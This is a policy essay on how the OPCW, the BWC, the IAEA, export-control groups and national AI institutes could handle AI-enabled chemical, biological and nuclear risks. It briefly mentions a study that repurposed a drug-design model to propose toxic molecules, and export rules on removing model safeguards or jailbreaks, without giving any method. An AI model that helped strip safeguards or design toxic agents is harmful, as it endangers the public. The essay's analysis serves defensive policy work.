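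The advisers were most concerned about AI combined with automated laboratories. Planning software can work backwards from a molecule to the steps and ingredients for making it. In a cloud laboratory, a customer sends instructions over the internet and machines carry out the experiment. A customer who used both might never buy an ingredient or touch the equipment, so officials who watch purchases would see only part of the activity. The advisers found that these laboratories are still most common in advanced research, but expect them to spread.

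They also cite a well-known study in which researchers changed the settings of a commercial drug-discovery model so that it generated tens of thousands of molecules predicted to be highly toxic. The study is good evidence that a drug-design tool can also be used to look for toxic molecules, but much weaker evidence about weapons, because a computer prediction does not show that anyone could make the molecule or that it would work.

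The advisers relied mainly on presentations and published research, not on their own tests of models, and they did not ask for the power to make developers submit to tests. They recommended that the OPCW keep a list of companies that offer AI planning software for chemistry, especially software that anyone can use without an identity check, and warn those companies about the risks. The companies could verify customers, block attempts to design prohibited chemicals and test their models for dangerous abilities before release.

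The OPCW should also draw up a list of signs of misuse, such as unusual patterns of questions or anonymous access for sensitive requests, so that national authorities can recognize them. The authorities generally don't see users' questions, however, so they may have nothing to check against the list. The OPCW should give the list to the companies as well, since they do see the questions, and governments would need to decide when a company has to report a match.

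Half of the recommendations concern the OPCW's own work. Member states send it declarations about their chemical plants and trade, in several languages and sometimes on paper. The advisers want software to convert these into searchable records, with an expert approving each one, and then to look for inconsistencies. For example, one country's declared exports of a chemical might not match another's declared imports. This is a good use of AI because an official can check any suspicious result against the original documents. Other proposals include analyzing satellite images before an inspection, training inspectors in simulated plants, and using an internal chatbot with no connection to outside networks.

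A riskier recommendation is to use AI to look for weapons chemicals and production routes that existing controls would miss. The results would help the OPCW prepare, but they would also help an attacker. In 2018 Dutch authorities caught Russian military intelligence officers trying to break into the organization's network from a car parked nearby. Russia is a member state, so the danger does not come only from outsiders. The OPCW should keep this work on isolated computers and give members only the detail they need to improve their controls.

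The OPCW has an unusually strong inspection power: any member can request a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member state, which has no right to refuse. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) notes that no member has ever used it. Inspectors could probably visit a cloud laboratory suspected of making a nerve agent and ask to see its records. But they would be looking for chemical weapons, and a model's knowledge of chemistry does not violate the treaty.

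Member states do not appear to have given the OPCW any role in testing models since the report came out. In the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*, in October 2026, Britain called on members to update verification in light of new technology, including through the 2028 review conference. At the annual conference a month later, it said that AI could help verification but also change "the nature and prevalence of the threat". It called Russia the gravest threat to the treaty in the same speech, published as the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*. Britain has good reason to rank Russia above AI, since it accuses Russia of using toxic chemicals in Ukraine now.

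### The biological convention and Trump's proposal

In September 2025, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an international effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with an AI verification system that everyone could trust. The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, called the idea brilliant and suggested writing it into international agreements, according to a Responsible Statecraft article that the Bulgarian newspaper Trud reprinted.

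Trump did not explain how the system would work. It might search scientific papers, satellite images, equipment purchases and disease reports for signs of a hidden program. Software can do this faster than people, but someone still has to find out what a suspicious pattern means. If the system examined 10,000 laboratories and wrongly flagged 1% of the lawful ones, about 100 lawful laboratories would come under suspicion. Inspectors could clear most of them with a visit, but the convention has no inspectors. AI could therefore make a biological inspectorate more efficient, but it could not replace one.

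The system would also need data that governments do not have to provide. Members have agreed to exchange yearly reports on subjects such as high-security laboratories and unusual outbreaks, but many never file one. A government accused on the basis of American software would want to know how the Americans had trained it. Several countries could build separate systems and run them on the same data. This would make an accusation harder to dismiss, but it would not settle who should investigate.

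The United States does not appear to have published a design or budget for the system. Its capacity to lead the effort is also doubtful. The White House had about 30 biosecurity specialists at the end of President Biden's term, according to UNN's *Trump administration fears that AI could facilitate the creation of biological weapons*, which relays a Washington Post report. By August 2026 it relied on a small group that included two CIA employees, an Air Force physician, a part-time RAND employee and a junior fellow without access to classified information.

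The convention's members were already negotiating how to strengthen it, mainly in a working group they created in 2022. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that when the group met in August 2026, the US delegation questioned references to "legally-binding" arrangements in the text on verification. Questioning those references does not rule out a voluntary AI system, but it fits poorly with a promise to enforce the treaty. Despite Peskov's praise for Trump's idea, Russia was one of two countries, along with Iran, that had raised objections in recent sessions.

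By the end of August, delegates had agreed formally or informally on 93.5% of the draft report. But no member is bound by any paragraph until all of them accept the whole text, so the group may be further from success than it looks. Even if they accept it, the draft would only set up another working group to discuss verification, not an inspectorate. The last session was scheduled for 7–11 December 2026, and the review conference that receives the report is due in 2027. The chair warned that some measures might have to wait for the next review conference, in 2032, unless members arrange to put them into effect at once.

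The draft's plan for regular scientific advice is more immediately useful for AI. CBW Events' *The closure of the Sixth Session and some reflections* (2025) describes how an earlier version drew on the OPCW's advisory board. Independent experts would report to members every year and could form temporary groups on particular subjects. In February 2024 the IAP, an international network of science academies, held a trial meeting on AI in Trieste. Its 38 experts, from 32 countries, concluded that members would need to review AI continuously. UNIDIR (2026) and the convention's support unit held further discussions on such a body during the August session.

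A yearly report would be much better than a review every five years but still too slow for rating individual models. Epoch AI found that open-weight models recently trailed closed ones by about four months, so a new model's abilities could be widely available before the experts' next report. The experts would be more useful if they told governments which abilities to test for and what evidence to request from developers.

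### Nuclear inspectors and the UN committee

The IAEA uses AI to help its inspectors. Its cameras in nuclear plants take vast numbers of pictures, most of which show nothing happening. Software can pick out the frames that show someone moving a container, and an inspector then decides whether the movement matches the plant's records. Inspectors also have seals, measurements and accounts to compare with the pictures, which makes a missed frame less serious. The agency uses similar tools to search published information and satellite images.

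The IAEA's inspection agreements don't give it a role in testing chatbots, because they cover nuclear material and related activities, not AI models. The agency might still learn how a state uses AI. Many states have accepted an additional protocol that requires them to declare certain research on enriching uranium or reprocessing fuel, even if the research uses no nuclear material. This could include a project that uses AI to improve an enrichment process. The state would then have to declare the project, but not the model, and inspectors could ask about it.

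Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty have mostly discussed AI in relation to controlling existing weapons. At the 2022 review conference, the United States, Britain and France promised to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. That promise deals with accidental war and does not cover proliferation, such as a model helping a state without nuclear weapons design a bomb. The 2026 review conference does not appear to have given any body the job of assessing models.

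The Resolution 1540 committee could do more without a new treaty. When the Security Council extended the committee's mandate in 2022 to run until 2032, it referred to rapid advances in science and technology but did not name AI. The committee keeps a record of each country's laws on weapons materials, and it could add a question on whether export controls cover AI models and chemical or biological design software. The answers would show where a developer could move to avoid a license requirement, though not which models are dangerous.

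### How a supplier group could list a model

Supplier groups are the most direct way to turn a finding about a model into a common rule on exports. They would go about it roughly as follows:

1. A member government proposes an entry and explains the weapons risk.
2. Officials and technical experts agree on a description that companies can apply to their products.
3. Every member accepts the text.
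4. Each member writes the entry into its own law and decides for itself which exports to allow.

A control-list description could use training compute, a test result or the software's function. Compute is easy to check but is a poor measure of weapons knowledge. A test result measures the risk more directly, but members would have to agree on a test and keep its questions secret. A functional description, such as "software specially designed to make a toxin harder to detect", avoids both problems but may also cover defensive work. The groups' lists generally exempt software in the public domain, so an open-weight model would probably not be covered unless members changed that exemption.

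The third step is slow because it requires consensus. If each of 42 governments independently had a 98% chance of accepting a draft, the chance that all of them would accept it would be about 43% (0.98⁴²). Real governments can bargain and revise a draft, but a single government can still block it. Russia belongs to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the Missile Technology Control Regime and the Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers conventional weapons and dual-use goods. New entries have become harder to agree on since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. In 2024 the United States and several partners therefore introduced matching national controls on quantum computers and some chipmaking technology without waiting for agreement in Wassenaar.

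Russia and China are not members of the Australia Group. That makes agreement easier, but it leaves out China, which produces many of the best open-weight models.

The group already controls some biological design software. In 2021 its members agreed to list software for certain DNA-making machines if the software can design and build working genetic elements from digital sequences. The entry applies only to software connected to listed equipment, so a protein-design model that runs on an ordinary server would probably fall outside it. The group does not appear to have listed AI design tools in their own right. The United States went further on its own in January 2025 and restricted exports of some laboratory instruments, partly because their data could help train biological AI models.

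These groups may do better to control equipment. Bajema and colleagues suggest that AI may affect weapons programs mainly through technologies that turn digital designs into physical things, such as 3D printers and gene synthesizers. Supplier groups have long experience of describing machines, and a government can stop a machine at the border even if the weapon design came from a downloaded model.

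### The 2013 control on intrusion software

Wassenaar's members have already tried to control software by its function, with mixed results. In December 2013 they added entries on "intrusion software", which gets past a computer's defenses to take data or change how a program runs. They wanted to stop companies such as Italy's Hacking Team from selling spyware to governments that used it against journalists and dissidents.

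The members listed the products used to create, deliver and control intrusion software, and the technology for developing it. They deliberately left out intrusion software itself, because otherwise a person who crossed a border with an infected phone would have been exporting it.

The last part caused most of the trouble, because security researchers write similar code to prove that a flaw is real, then explain the flaw to the company that can fix it. If the company is abroad, the explanation could count as an export of controlled technology. When the US Commerce Department proposed a strict version of the rule in 2015, Google said it might need tens of thousands of licenses. The same year, HP withdrew from a hacking contest in Tokyo, where researchers show new flaws to manufacturers, because it was unsure what Japan's version of the rule required.

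Commerce abandoned its draft and asked Wassenaar's members to change the entries. In December 2017 they exempted technology that people exchange to report vulnerabilities or respond to cyberattacks, and narrowed the entry on software. The American rule took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original decision. Wassenaar's correction alone took four years, 12 times as long as open-weight models would need to make up a four-month lag.

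A rule on AI models could repeat the mistake. If a supplier group listed "technology for removing a model's safeguards against weapons requests", the rule would cover someone who sells such a service to a terrorist group. It would also cover Amazon's researchers if they found a weapons-related jailbreak and reported it to a foreign developer, and Britain's AI Security Institute if it shared test methods with its American counterpart. The first draft should therefore include the exemptions for evaluators and for reports to developers.

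The spyware case also shows that listing an item guarantees little when each government makes its own licensing decisions. Italy allowed Hacking Team to sell in dozens of countries before revoking the permission in 2016. Members could differ just as widely in licensing a listed AI model, especially if one wanted its own developer to succeed abroad.

### Whether an "IAEA for AI" could work

Some researchers want a new inspectorate instead. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an International AI Agency that would set common standards for national AI rules and check that countries meet them. Under a related agreement, only countries with certified rules could import the most advanced AI chips. The agency would grow out of joint model evaluations and would later audit data centers.

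Belfield's strongest evidence is that many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies, while each type of dual-use good on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Governments could therefore restrict chips more easily than some nuclear equipment. Access to chips would also give countries a reason to accept inspection, much as access to civilian nuclear technology did under the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

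Nuclear inspection had other advantages. A bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and producing either usually takes a large plant. The IAEA sets a "significant quantity" for each material (8 kg for plutonium) and plans its inspections to detect the loss of that much in time for other governments to react. Inspectors can do this without knowing how to build a bomb. Despite their rivalry, the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to keep other countries from getting a bomb.

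Large training runs resemble nuclear production in some respects. They need thousands of chips in buildings that use a lot of electricity, so inspectors could count the chips and compare their use with the owner's records. Inspectors could not account for finished models as they do for nuclear material, because copying the weights leaves no shortfall to find.

Research on training methods is even harder to inspect. Scher cites an estimate that researchers developed about half of the algorithmic innovations in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with the computing power of fewer than eight advanced chips. He knows of no way to find all such small clusters reliably. As methods improve, more of the risk could also come from projects that use less computing power than inspectors watch for. Belfield accepts that his proposals would be much less compelling if algorithms improved greatly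 or developers learned to spread training over many sites.

Inspectors would also need something to measure. Under a 1987 missile treaty, the Soviet Union had to give up its SS-20 but could keep the SS-25, which had an identical first stage. American inspectors told them apart by their neutron radiation, as Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* explains. A model's weights give no outward sign of what the model will do. Questioning the model is a kind of measurement, but the result depends on the evaluators' skill and may not hold after further training.

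For weapons risks, secrecy is an even greater obstacle. An international team would need the same classified knowledge of bomb design as the NNSA's testers, and the nuclear powers may not help other states acquire it. The IAEA faced a similar problem in Libya in 2004 and relied on experts from nuclear-weapon states to examine bomb designs. A world AI agency could do the same, but those experts would in effect be the national evaluators who already do this work. The agency's own staff could confirm which model the experts had tested and whether the safeguards were on.

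An "IAEA for AI" is therefore better suited to controlling AI itself than to preventing the spread of weapons. Scher's 28 possible verification methods, which range from rewards for whistleblowers to auditors stationed inside AI companies, are meant to enforce a halt to developing superintelligence. Such a halt could keep more dangerous models from appearing, but it would not stop a chemist from using a capable model already on a private computer.

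### National institutes and US-China talks

Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) argue in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* that AI laboratories can now change global security faster than states and international organizations can write rules. Cooperation between existing evaluators avoids some of that delay because it needs no treaty. A network of government AI institutes already links Britain, the United States, Japan, Singapore, the EU's AI Office and others. The joint British and American test of Kimi K3 in July 2026 shows that two institutes can work together quickly, though it covered only hacking.

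The network has technical staff that the treaty bodies lack, but most of its members can't compel developers to cooperate, and they can't all see the same classified information. The United States, Britain, Canada and Australia already share intelligence closely, so they could test models together against classified weapons knowledge. They could then give the wider network a common scale for uplift and a broad rating for each model. An export office in Tokyo could use such a rating without seeing the model's answers.

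The UN has a separate scientific panel, which published the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) in July. Such a panel can give poorer countries an independent summary of the evidence. But the General Assembly limited the panel to non-military matters and to assessing existing research, so it cannot replace institutes that test models.

China does not belong to the institutes' network. Its government held talks on AI with the United States in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi, the two governments agreed to a new AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios.

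That channel could be useful for nonproliferation even if the dialogue produces no treaty. If a pre-release test, like the one of Kimi K3, found that a Chinese model gave serious help with a pathogen, American officials could warn Beijing in time to delay the release, without revealing the dangerous answers. China's government can put far more pressure on a Chinese company than any foreign regulator can, and an epidemic would threaten China's population too.

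The main difficulty is trust, since Beijing might see an American warning about a Chinese model as an attempt to hold back a competitor, and Washington would suspect the same of a Chinese warning about an American model. The two governments could agree in advance that a third country's institute, such as Singapore's, will repeat any test that either side disputes.
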